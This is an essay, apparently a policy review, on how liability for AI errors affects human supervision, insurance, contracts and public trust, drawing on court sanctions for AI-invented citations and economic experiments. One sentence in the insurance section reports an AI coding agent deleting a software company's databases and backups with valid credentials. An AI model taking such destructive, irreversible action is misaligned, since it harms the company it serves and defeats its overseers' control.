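A statement giving physicians full responsibility made almost no difference compared with no statement. Liu and Wu conclude that liability pressure alone may not be enough to overcome the biases that mislead physicians. But the trial's groups were too small to rule out an improvement of nearly ten percentage points or a similar decline. Physicians are also used to being responsible for their diagnoses, so they may have learned nothing new from the statement.

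The comparison between full and equal responsibility gives more support to the idea that liability deters carelessness. Physicians who bore all the responsibility were right ten percentage points more often than those who shared it, a difference that was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). This fits the worry that people take less care when they share the blame, though the researchers didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt.

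The group that received reminders ended with the highest accuracy and the equal-responsibility group with the lowest, although both changed their answers more often than the other groups. So the reminders seem to have helped physicians choose which advice to follow. This may have had little to do with responsibility, since a prompt to think again at the moment of disagreement might have worked without mentioning it. The trial had no group that could test this.

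Nobody could sue these physicians, and no patient was at risk. The trial therefore tests what people do when researchers tell them they are responsible. They may act quite differently when they could lose money or their licence.

### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Courts offer a test of whether liability makes supervision more careful, because lawyers can be penalized for inaccurate filings. AI chatbots sometimes invent court rulings, and lawyers have long had a duty to ensure their filings are accurate, however they produce them. In a 2023 case against the airline Avianca, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited at least six non-existent rulings, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

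Lawyers should be easy to deter. The court punishes the lawyer who signs the filing, and that lawyer can confirm that a ruling exists by looking it up, which is much easier than checking a diagnosis. If the threat of a penalty doesn't work on lawyers, it's hard to see why it would work on a hospital clerk.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. Among these, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October. In April, KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported that well-publicised fines didn't seem to have had much effect.

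The count alone can't show this, because lawyers were also using AI more. A State Bar of Texas survey found that AI use among the state's lawyers rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to KSAT's *Appeals court flags AI-generated fake cases in San Antonio ISD lawsuit* (2026). If lawyers filed 10,000 briefs written with AI one year, 50 of them with invented rulings, and 40,000 the next year, 100 of them with invented rulings, the number of bad briefs would double even though their share halved. Nobody knows how many briefs are written with AI, so nobody can calculate the real share.

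Growing use of AI probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Cases involving lawyers were about 26 times as common in 2026 as in 2024, while the share of Texas lawyers using AI only doubled. Those lawyers may have used it for many more filings, and judges and opposing lawyers learned to look for invented rulings. Charlotin started the database in April 2025, which may have made later cases easier to find. Under any of these explanations, lawyers could have become more careful, less careful or neither.

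The number of new cases then began to fall. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin logged 462 new cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The total had reached 2,334 by late November. If lawyers' use of AI kept growing, the share of filings with invented rulings probably fell. But the latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more cases, and a fall in invented rulings doesn't mean that other errors are falling. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) also reports the decline and a warning that the risks of using AI in court now go beyond hallucinations.

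Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the fall. If so, it doesn't show that supervisors became more careful. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Legal research tools that look up rulings before answering may have improved more than the models themselves, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Deterrence could explain part of the fall, but the figures can't separate its effect from that of better technology.

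One possible test is to compare lawyers with people who represent themselves, who have no licence to lose. If penalties work, invented rulings should fall faster among lawyers. People representing themselves account for most of the American cases in Vaquill's count, with 885 against 587 for lawyers. Canadian courts have mostly been lenient in similar cases. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that people representing themselves account for 83% of these, and that 77% of the proceedings ended with a warning or no recorded sanction. But the quarterly figures that Robert reports combine both groups, so they can't be used for this test.

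A difference between the groups would still be hard to interpret. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that people without lawyers often don't know that AI can invent rulings and don't have access to commercial legal databases. Penalties can't make people check for invented rulings if they don't know AI produces them.

### Are the penalties large enough?

The penalties may also be too small or too rare for a fair test. Vaquill found a sum of money in only 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours, worth $600, to check every citation in a brief. Suppose one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented ruling, and the court notices half of these and always imposes a $3,000 fine. The expected fine for not checking is then $75. A lawyer who cared only about the fine would skip the check unless getting caught cost at least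 $24,000. The damage to a lawyer's reputation could easily be worth that much, and some penalties are much larger, with the total reaching about $110,000 in one Oregon case.

Courts also enforce the duty unevenly. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in which the federal appeals court in Chicago only reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for what he called an astonishing number of errors. Other courts have increased their penalties after concluding that lighter ones hadn't worked.

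Some lawyers keep filing false citations even when a penalty is almost certain. In a trademark case in New York, a lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. When the court demanded an explanation, the lawyer's response contained another false citation, and so did a later brief. The lawyer had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations personally. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered judgment against the lawyer's client as a result and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees.

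Other failures come from relying on colleagues. In December 2025 an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 for invented citations, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The partner had used ChatGPT and knew that other partners would review the brief. They did, but the lead lawyer said checking the cases wasn't part of the final review. Several lawyers at the firm had published articles about the danger of using AI without verification.

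Stories like these are little evidence of how often deterrence works. Charlotin's database includes only people whom the threat of a penalty didn't deter, so it leaves out lawyers who read about the New York case and spent an extra hour checking citations.

### Defensive supervision

Critics of liability reply that it encourages people to protect themselves by lowering what they expect to pay, and careful supervision is only one way to do that.

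Liability can lead a doctor to order a test that isn't worth its cost. If a doctor thinks there is a 0.2% chance that an AI system was right to flag a scan, and a missed disease would cost the patient $50,000, the expected harm from ignoring the flag is $100. A further test would cost $300, but a doctor who would have to pay for the missed disease and doesn't pay for the test will order it anyway. Mock jurors are also more likely to hold doctors liable if they overrule an AI, which gives the doctor more reason to order the test. The doctor looks cautious but is no longer using the judgement the job requires.

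Another defence is to avoid AI altogether, even when it would help. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the *developer* liable can have this effect. An expert who cares about her reputation may foresee that she won't bother to check the AI's advice, and so prefer the safe treatment without it. When she is liable herself, she knows that she will check, which makes her more willing to use the system.

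People can also satisfy a rule without taking more care. Some courts require lawyers to label any material they produced with AI, so that judges know what to check. Joe Patrice, a lawyer turned journalist, told KIOS that AI is becoming part of almost all the software lawyers use, so a cautious lawyer would have to put the label on everything. The label would then protect the lawyer without helping the judge decide what to check.

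These are good objections to some liability rules, but not to all. The doctor orders a wasteful test because the law makes the doctor liable for a missed disease but not for an unnecessary test. A hospital with a fixed budget that was liable for the missed disease and also paid for the test would weigh the $100 against the $300 and prefer to skip the test. But the hospital relies on its doctors to read the scans, so it would still have to persuade them to check carefully, perhaps with time, training and reminders like those in Liu and Wu's trial, without giving each doctor a personal reason to be afraid.

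## What can keep a liability rule from working?

Liability for missed diseases gives a hospital a reason to supervise its AI tools well, but only if the hospital expects to pay. It may not expect to, because few patients file claims or because a contract or insurance policy shifts the cost to someone else. Some harms are also so large that the liable company would go bankrupt before it had paid for them.

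### Do people claim?

People might give up more easily when a computer has wronged them, since it is harder to know whom to sue. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a study for the research organisation RAND, tested this by having 5,000 Americans read two stories. In the first, a well-qualified applicant is turned down for a job after a résumé check and a video interview. In the second, a state agency wrongly rejects an unemployed person's claim for benefits as possible fraud. Participants were randomly assigned to read that either an AI algorithm or human staff had made the decision. They then imagined being the person in the story and said how likely they were to take legal action.

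The table shows the share who said they were likely to take each step, among participants who thought the decision unfair.

| Who decided what | Complain or appeal | Sue | Join a class action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rejected the job applicant | 48.5% | 24.6% | 48.0% |
| Staff rejected the job applicant | 46.0% | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| AI refused the benefits | 87.2% | 43.4% | 61.1% |
| Staff refused the benefits | 79.8% | 41.0% | 55.8% |

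People were about as willing to sue over an AI system's decision as over a human's. In both stories, they were more willing to join a class action when an AI system had made the decision, and in the story about refused benefits they were also more willing to complain.

The percentages exclude people who saw nothing unfair, and far more people objected to the AI than to the staff. In the job story, 65% thought the AI's decision was unfair, compared with 23% for the staff's. If only people who thought the decision unfair would sue, that is about 16% of everyone who read about the AI and 6% of everyone who read about staff.

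But people who say they would sue may not do it. In the nH Predict lawsuit, the families alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal when the insurer refuses to pay. The participants in the experiment also knew that AI had made the decision, whereas employers rarely tell applicants why they were rejected, as Treyger and colleagues point out. The EU AI Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved won't apply to most uses until December 2027. It is unclear how many people harmed by AI now find out that it was involved.

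Cost also deters victims from suing. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), written to support the AI Liability Directive, estimated that a victim would have to spend €4,149 more on technical experts if AI was involved. Easing the burden of proof would have saved the victim about €2,000 of this and cost the defendant between €200 and €1,600. These figures are experts' estimates, because there were hardly any cases to study. They also leave out people who never sue because they can't identify the liable party or expect to lose.

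Jake Moffatt won C$650.88 from Air Canada without an expert, because anyone could read what the chatbot had written. Someone with a claim of that size against an opaque credit-scoring system would lose money even if they won, because the expert would cost more than the award. Class actions help by spreading the cost across many claimants, and they suit AI because one system can make the same mistake thousands of times. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan computer system wrongly accused thousands of benefit claimants of fraud.

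Other victims may have no good claim at all. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* describes a legal analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the law firm AWO. They examined four realistic cases of harm from AI assistants and struggled to find effective redress for the victims in any of them.

### Contracts that move the cost

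A victim who does claim may be paid by a company that had little control over the mistake. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard terms for businesses, under which OpenAI's total liability "will not exceed the total amount customer paid to OpenAI during the twelve months" before the event.

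Suppose a clinic pays OpenAI $2,000 a month for a model that summarises patients' records. The model leaves out an allergy, a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, and the clinic has to pay the patient $500,000. Under this clause, the clinic could recover at most $24,000 from OpenAI. The patient could still sue OpenAI directly, but would have to prove a case against a company that never treated them.

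Providers accept some of the risk. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI promises to cover customers who are sued for intellectual property infringement over the model's output, with exceptions that depend partly on what the customer knew or should have known. CSIS reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google make similar promises, but that these don't cover injury, discrimination or defamation.

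There is a case for making the customer pay, because a customer knows whether it will use the model to write birthday cards or prescriptions, and OpenAI can't easily tell. If both sides bargained with good information, they would tend to leave each risk with whoever could prevent it most cheaply. But most customers don't bargain. CSIS cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute which found that most businesses face standard clauses moving liability away from large AI vendors. CSIS adds that even big companies accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few companies sell the best models. A cap of $24,000 also gives OpenAI little reason to make the model more accurate for the clinic's sake.

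Legal limits on contract clauses that exclude or reduce liability mainly protect injured people. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to reduce what it owes the victim. English law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other exclusions in its standard terms have to be reasonable. Within those limits, companies have a lot of freedom to divide liability among themselves. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal panel, expects contracts to be the main way companies that build, sell and use AI do this.

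Disclaimers are weaker than contracts. A chatbot's warning that it makes mistakes may affect what its user can claim, but the publishers who took Google to court in Munich weren't using its search engine when it produced defamatory statements about them.

### Insurance as a supervisor

Companies can also pay an insurer to take the risk. Suppose a clinic has a 1-in-200 chance each year of owing a patient $10 million. An insurer with 1,000 such clients can expect about five claims a year, or $50 million, and can cover them by charging each clinic a little over $50,000 a year. The clinic gets a predictable bill, and the patient gets paid even if the clinic has no money.

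An insured clinic has less reason to check its AI system's work, because the insurer pays for the mistakes. Insurers can respond by charging careless clients more, or by refusing to cover them until they take precautions. American fire insurers did this so thoroughly that in 1896 they founded the organization that still writes many of the country's model fire codes.

CSIS reports that Beazley asks clients how they govern their AI systems before insuring them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, insures AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard and sends in outside evaluators every quarter. An insurer could go further and require the people who supervise a hospital's AI to catch a minimum share of planted errors.

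Insurance against hacking has a discouraging record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, discussed by CSIS, that insurers competed on price and coverage, asked for few security measures and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers may even have helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransom payments.

### Insurers back away

Since late 2025 many American insurers have prepared to stop covering AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a clause that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under this clause, a company could lose its cover because an opponent mentioned AI in a lawsuit, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

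In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. More than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS, which cites an April report that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests they received.

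Insurers say they can't price the risk because they don't know which AI systems their clients use or how well anyone supervises them. In a 2025 survey by a Lloyd's of London trade body, most answers rested on opinion because insurers had so little data.

Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI may choose not to. AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) says many AI losses still fall under ordinary policies. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October 2026 that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to go elsewhere. CSIS fears that businesses will treat uninsurable AI as if it were banned. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries will prove exaggerated, since existing policies already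 pay some AI claims and a specialist market is growing.

The market for AI insurance is small. Munich Re, one of the biggest sellers, covers up to $50 million in losses from AI model errors. Insurers that cover hacking have started to include AI explicitly, but Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. These policies also tend to assume that an intruder caused the damage, but there was no intruder in April 2026, when an AI coding agent used valid credentials to delete a software company's databases and backups.

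Insurance cover can also depend on whether a person reviewed the AI's output. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system invents a detail in its notes on a patient, who then dies after a misdiagnosis. Malpractice insurance should pay if the doctor read the note and missed the mistake, but it's less clear whether it would if the note led to a prescription without a doctor's review. This gives hospitals a reason to have a doctor review the notes, but skimming them may be enough to keep the cover.

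In 2022 the Commission instead expected a competitive insurance market to develop, and any rise in premiums due to missing data to fade quickly. It estimated that easing the burden of proof would raise the part of liability premiums that covers AI by 15%. Adding strict liability for some especially risky uses would raise it by 25%, and also making insurance compulsory for those uses would raise it by 35%. These figures were assumptions rather than forecasts from claims data, and they mean little for a company that can't buy cover at any price.

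### Harms too large to pay for

Insurers are even more wary of a mistake that affects all their clients at once. The calculation for the 1,000 clinics works only if their accidents are largely independent. If all 1,000 use the same model and it fails at every clinic on the same day, the insurer could owe $10 billion instead of $50 million. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

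The largest AI companies have therefore been able to buy far less cover than they want. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks in 2025. Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports AIUC's estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in high estimates, but even a tenth of that amount would bankrupt most companies.

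Liability is a weaker deterrent when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, because the company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1-in-10,000 risk each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100,000. It would refuse to spend $1 million a year on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $10 million a year in expected harm.

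**Compulsory insurance** is one remedy. If the law made this company carry another $10 billion of cover, the premium would be at least $1 million a year, and the precaution would pay for itself. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory cover modelled on nuclear insurance. Under the American scheme, each plant operator buys private insurance, the industry shares the cost of a larger accident, and the federal government backs both.

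The example works only if the insurer can see that the company took the precaution and lowers the premium, which AI insurers find difficult. A law also can't make companies buy cover that nobody sells. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that cover worth billions for these liabilities "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". If the government supplied it cheaply, taxpayers would subsidise the risk. CSIS adds that America has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, whereas businesses have built the same few AI models into millions of processes. In 2022 the Commission postponed deciding whether to require insurance, partly because it couldn't yet say precisely which AI systems the duty should cover.

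**Punitive damages for near misses** would make companies pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, courts should add damages for the larger risk. Suppose there are 1,000 small incidents for every disaster of the kind described above, in which the company could never pay $99 billion of the harm. Courts would spread that $99 billion over the 1,000 incidents, adding $99 million to the damages for each.

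A court would have to estimate the odds of something that didn't happen, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. If the incident itself did $1 million of damage, the award would be 99 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Congress or the states could clarify the rule by statute, though the constitutional limit might still apply. The remedy also works only if the victim sues, and Hugging Face, which suffered the best-known near miss of 2026, chose not to. Companies that expect to pay heavily for near misses also have a strong reason to keep quiet about them.

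**Direct regulation** doesn't depend on victims suing or on the company's wealth, because a regulator can require a precaution or stop a dangerous test before anyone is harmed. Chen and Hua's model also favours regulation for extreme risks. But regulators need to know which precautions work, and they usually know less about an AI model than its developer does. There may also be too few of them to check that companies comply.

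Some American states are trying to get the expertise from private inspectors. Connecticut will license up to five organisations from July 2027 to verify AI systems, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence if somebody sues it. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified company isn't liable for the kind of harm the inspectors checked. Victims could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of dangers that the company hid from the inspectors. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and sponsored the CSIS paper that recommends it. Under the Ohio bill, if an honest company passed but the inspectors missed a danger, the victims would usually bear the loss.

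## Why would liability lead people to trust AI?

If a liability rule works as lawmakers intend, companies expect to pay for the harm their AI systems cause, and victims expect to get the money. There are at least four possible reasons this would make the public trust AI more, and each leads to a different prediction.

### Four mechanisms

Imagine a bank that offers its customers an AI agent to pay their bills. The agent occasionally pays the wrong person.

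Liability might make the agent safer. A bank that has to refund every wrong payment will spend more on preventing them, so the agent will deserve more trust. If liability works this way, trust should rise slowly, after mistakes have become rarer, and only among people who can learn of the improvement. Customers wouldn't need to know that the law exists, but a law that didn't make the agent more reliable wouldn't increase their trust.

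Liability also promises **compensation**, which lowers the expected loss from relying on an AI agent. Suppose that each year the agent saves a customer $40 worth of time but has a 1% chance of losing them $5,000. The expected loss is $50, so the agent isn't worth using. If the customer expects a 50% chance of getting the money back, the expected loss falls to $25 and the agent is worth using, even though they think it is just as likely to make mistakes. On this account, people should start using AI as soon as they learn about their rights. The effect should be strong for lost money and weak for harms that money does little to repair, such as a missed cancer.

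Customers can't see how good a bank's AI agent is, but the bank can signal its quality by accepting liability for its mistakes. Suppose a good agent makes a serious mistake for 1 customer in 1,000 each year, a poor one does so for 1 in 50, and a bank can promise $1,000 for each mistake. The promise costs an average of $1 per customer each year with the good agent and $20 with the poor one. If customers will pay $10 more a year for an agent that comes with the promise, only the bank with the good agent gains by making it. Andreas Bauer's model, in which firms promise penalties to prove they have real reviewers, works the same way.

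Accepting liability is a signal only if it is voluntary. If the law makes both banks pay, customers can't use liability to judge which bank has the better agent, though the bank with the poor one may have to raise its price or withdraw it. So signaling should increase trust in companies that accept more liability than they have to, but not in AI generally. It also fails if a bad provider expects to go bankrupt before the claims arrive, because its promises then cost it little.

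Finally, clear liability rules give deployers **certainty**. A bank that can't tell whether it would be liable can't price or insure the risk, so it may not offer an AI agent at all. The rule only has to be clear, so one that makes banks liable for very little might encourage them even more than one that makes them liable for everything. Certainty therefore helps explain why companies would adopt AI, but not why the public would trust it.

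### The Commission's case in 2022

The European Commission's proposal for an AI Liability Directive argued that liability would build trust mainly through compensation and certainty. Its explanatory memorandum said that the new rules "will promote trust in AI" by ensuring that victims get compensation. The preamble to the proposed law was more cautious, saying that gaps in compensation "may contribute to a lower level of societal acceptance of AI". The Commission also said that liability gives companies a reason to follow safety rules, but it presented this as a benefit for health and safety rather than a source of trust.

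The Commission's figures concern legal certainty for companies and don't show that the public would trust AI more. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to use AI but hadn't started named liability as an obstacle, making it the most cited external one. A Deloitte study estimated that harmonising liability rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market in 2025, mostly through lower legal costs and fewer differences between countries.

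The proposal also fits poorly with the argument that supervision needs liability. It would not have eased the burden of proof where an AI system only advised and a person decided, so any trust that compensation created would mostly have been in AI that acts without a supervisor's approval.

According to the preamble, the Commission also wanted to maintain trust in the judicial system by giving victims of AI the same protection as victims of other technologies. Someone who believes that a court will compensate them for their losses trusts the court, but may not trust the AI system at all.

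### Can a law create trust?

In *Regulating for trust*, Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues (2024) drew on automation research to identify 16 factors that affect people's trust in AI. They concluded that law can influence some much more than others. Rules about which tasks AI may perform are more likely to affect trust than measures to make people aware of automation bias. The EU AI Act includes both.

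Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) also doubted that the AI Act could engineer citizens' trust, and warned that people's trust in AI systems may not match how trustworthy the systems are. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) summarises their critique and points to the Act's assumption that people would not be comfortable paying for a public service that used AI they didn't trust. That may be true, but people use many things they distrust because they have no alternative. Someone claiming unemployment benefits, for example, can't take their claim to a different state.

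Trust may also affect liability rules. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024) argue in *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union* that distrust leads governments to regulate. If so, the strictest liability rules may be in countries where people already trusted AI least, and comparing countries could make liability appear to reduce trust.

A law can help people trust AI without creating that trust by itself. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024), an article about AI in healthcare, describes the Act as an attempt to create an "epistemic environment of trust", roughly one in which people have good grounds for deciding what to trust. Liability could contribute because lawsuits can force companies to disclose how their products failed. But most patients will never read a court judgment. Solaiman (2025), in *The European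 Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, reports the criticism that the Act's focus on risk neglects relationships, which matter a great deal in healthcare. A patient may accept an AI diagnosis because they trust their doctor, without knowing who would be liable for it.

### Trust built on distrust

Another reply is that safeguards help people trust because they are designed on the assumption that someone will misbehave. Courts use twelve jurors rather than one partly because any one juror might be corrupt. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka called this the "paradox of democracy": elections, courts and the separation of powers are based on distrust of officials, and people can trust officials more because of them.

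Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, applies this idea to the people who supervise AI. His proposals include requiring institutions to justify their use of AI with evidence that oversight works, rotating the auditors who check AI systems, and letting people challenge failures of oversight in court. He also suggests considering liability for supervisors in fields where it doesn't exist yet, since many of them don't face the kind of malpractice claims that doctors do.

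On this view, liability could support trust even if hardly anyone sued, just as a fire brigade reassures people whose houses never burn. But Sztompka was explaining trust across a whole society, where many safeguards work together, and a single liability rule would do much less. Individual liability also risks turning supervisors into moral crumple zones. Laux notes that people can hold a supervisor to account only if they find out how the supervision failed, and the nH Predict case suggests this is difficult.

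Visible safeguards might also frighten people. The legal scholar Orly Lobel, in *Behavioral Law & Policy of AI Trust*, worries that requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI may create an irrational aversion to it. She cites an experiment in which radiologists rated the same advice as worse when it was labeled as AI. A special liability rule for AI could have a similar effect if people take it as a warning that AI is unusually dangerous. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) treats some distrust as a crucial part of using AI in a way that respects human autonomy, and on that view not all of this effect would be a loss.

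### Is trust the right aim?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks the aim should be trustworthiness, and evidence that lets people tell who is trustworthy, rather than more trust, because trusting someone who doesn't deserve it is a mistake. By that standard, some of the four mechanisms are better than others. Safer systems deserve more trust, and honest signals help people decide where to place it. Compensation and certainty can both make people use AI more even if it is no more reliable.

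Trustworthiness may not be enough to earn trust, though. Estella (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that trust also depends on the person who trusts, because someone who is afraid to trust anybody will not trust even the most reliable person. Lobel thinks that people who distrust good AI systems miss out on their benefits, and wants policy to aim for the right amount of trust. O'Neill could accept both points, because she also wants people to trust what deserves it. A harder problem for her is that a government has to know what makes an AI system trustworthy before it can aim for that, and *Keep Trusting* notes that there is still no consensus on the question.

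The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects on different grounds, arguing that AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. It is a product, and trust should be placed in the people who make and use it. Estella reaches a similar conclusion. He defines trust as the expectation that someone will keep a commitment, and holds that only people make commitments. He argues that because the AI Act requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, trust in the system is really trust in that person. He therefore doubts that the Commission can build trust in AI by regulating its risks, and would rather talk about whether AI is reliable, accurate and under control.

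This objection weakens the case for liability less than it seems to. Bryson herself advised on the AI Act and, in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025), calls it "a rock-solid piece of legislation". Her objection, like Karen Jones's view of trust, still leaves liability with the right party. The argument's last step would then be that people trust companies that have to answer for their AI.

The objection is more serious for supervision. If the public is really trusting the supervisor, that trust is misplaced whenever the supervisor can't catch the system's errors. Laux cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear a human is in the loop, and warns that this trust can harm them if the oversight doesn't work.

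### Relying without trusting

Where governments insure bank deposits, few customers study their bank's loans before opening an account. They don't need to trust the bank because they expect the government to repay them if the bank fails. Liability for AI could similarly lead people to rely on AI systems without caring whether the companies behind them are careful. Economists call this crowding out, because the legal protection takes the place of trust. The protection can also make companies less trustworthy, since being careful no longer wins them customers.

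Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, tested this idea with 154 participants at Berkeley and Harvard, who played a contract game for money over nine rounds. The instructions used neutral language, but one player was in effect a buyer and the other a seller. The buyer chose whether to enter a contract. If the buyer declined, each player got 50 cents. If the buyer entered, the seller could keep the contract, which gave each player $1.50, or break it. If the seller broke it, a card draw decided whether the law enforced it. With enforcement, the buyer still got $1.50 and the seller got $1.20. Without it, the buyer got 20 cents and the seller got $2.50.

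The researchers varied the chance of enforcement. The table shows the average payoffs from a broken contract.

| Chance of enforcement | Buyer's average | Seller's average | What players who care only about money do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.33 | $2.37 | Buyer stays out |
| 50% | $0.85 | $1.85 | Buyer enters, seller breaks the contract |
| 90% | $1.37 | $1.33 | Buyer enters, seller keeps the contract |

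With a 50% chance of enforcement, a buyer does better by entering the contract even if the seller is certain to cheat, because entering yields 85 cents on average and staying out yields 50. Buyers therefore have no reason to look for honest sellers, and cheats earn more than honest sellers do. With a 10% chance, buyers should deal only with sellers they trust, so honesty is profitable. Bohnet and colleagues predicted that honesty would spread when enforcement was weak and die out when it was moderate.

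In the sessions where players met a new partner each round, buyers facing a 50% chance of enforcement entered 78 of 84 possible contracts, and sellers broke 53 of them. With a 90% chance, buyers always entered and sellers kept 36 of 42 contracts. From the fourth round on, the chance of enforcement was 10% for every group, including two that had started at that level. Sellers kept 41% of contracts in the fourth round and 77% in the last.

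If AI companies are like the sellers, partial liability could be worse than almost none. Current law may well impose only partial liability, since Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada but many other victims have no good claim.

The experiment is weaker support for "less law" than its title suggests. Under weak enforcement, 35 of 69 buyers stayed out even in the last round, and players made and kept only 26 of 69 possible contracts, a far smaller share than under strong enforcement. Weak enforcement protected buyers partly by deterring them from trading. The theory also assumes that buyers can recognise honest sellers fairly well. Bohnet and colleagues show that if buyers can't, honesty dies out under weak enforcement too. A customer choosing between two AI systems may be unable to tell which seller is honest.

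Reputation also changed the result. In one session the same pairs played together throughout, and sellers kept 22 of 23 contracts in the first three rounds, although the chance of enforcement was only 50%. A bank that wants to keep its customers is more like these sellers, while an employer whose AI system rejects an applicant may never deal with that person again.

A newer experiment found that law and trust can strengthen each other. *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which employers offered wages to workers, who then chose how hard to work. To make some employers more trusting than others, the researchers showed some of them workers who had behaved well in earlier sessions and showed the rest workers who had behaved badly. When wage promises weren't binding, employers usually broke them, workers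 did little, and the employers' initial trust made no difference. When promises were binding and employers could see each worker's record, trusting employers paid more, found the workers who responded with effort, and kept doing better than distrustful ones. With binding promises but no records, the benefit of trust faded.

For AI, this suggests that enforceable promises work best when customers can also see a company's record, which is close to the signalling mechanism. However, the promises bound the employers and left the workers' effort voluntary, whereas liability for AI binds the party the public is asked to trust, as in the older experiment.

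It may also matter who makes the rule. *Trust and the Law* (2022), a review of this research, reports that in experiments, rules imposed from outside tend to replace trust, while rules that participants adopt by referendum tend to increase cooperation. A law passed by an elected parliament falls somewhere between the two.

### The argument that liability deters adoption

All four mechanisms assume that people have an AI system to use, but critics of liability reply that companies may decide not to offer one. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes this case against state laws such as Colorado's. As that law then stood, companies that used AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing had a duty to avoid discrimination. If a company met all the requirements, courts would presume that it had taken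 reasonable care, but that presumption could still be rebutted.

AEI argues that such rules discourage the use of AI where it could do the most good, since an algorithm can be tested and corrected more easily than a prejudiced manager. Large companies can afford the audits, lawyers and insurance, but start-ups and charities often can't. AEI would rather apply general law to everyone, because a job candidate rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. It prefers Utah's approach, under which using AI is no defence to breaking consumer protection law but brings no special penalties.

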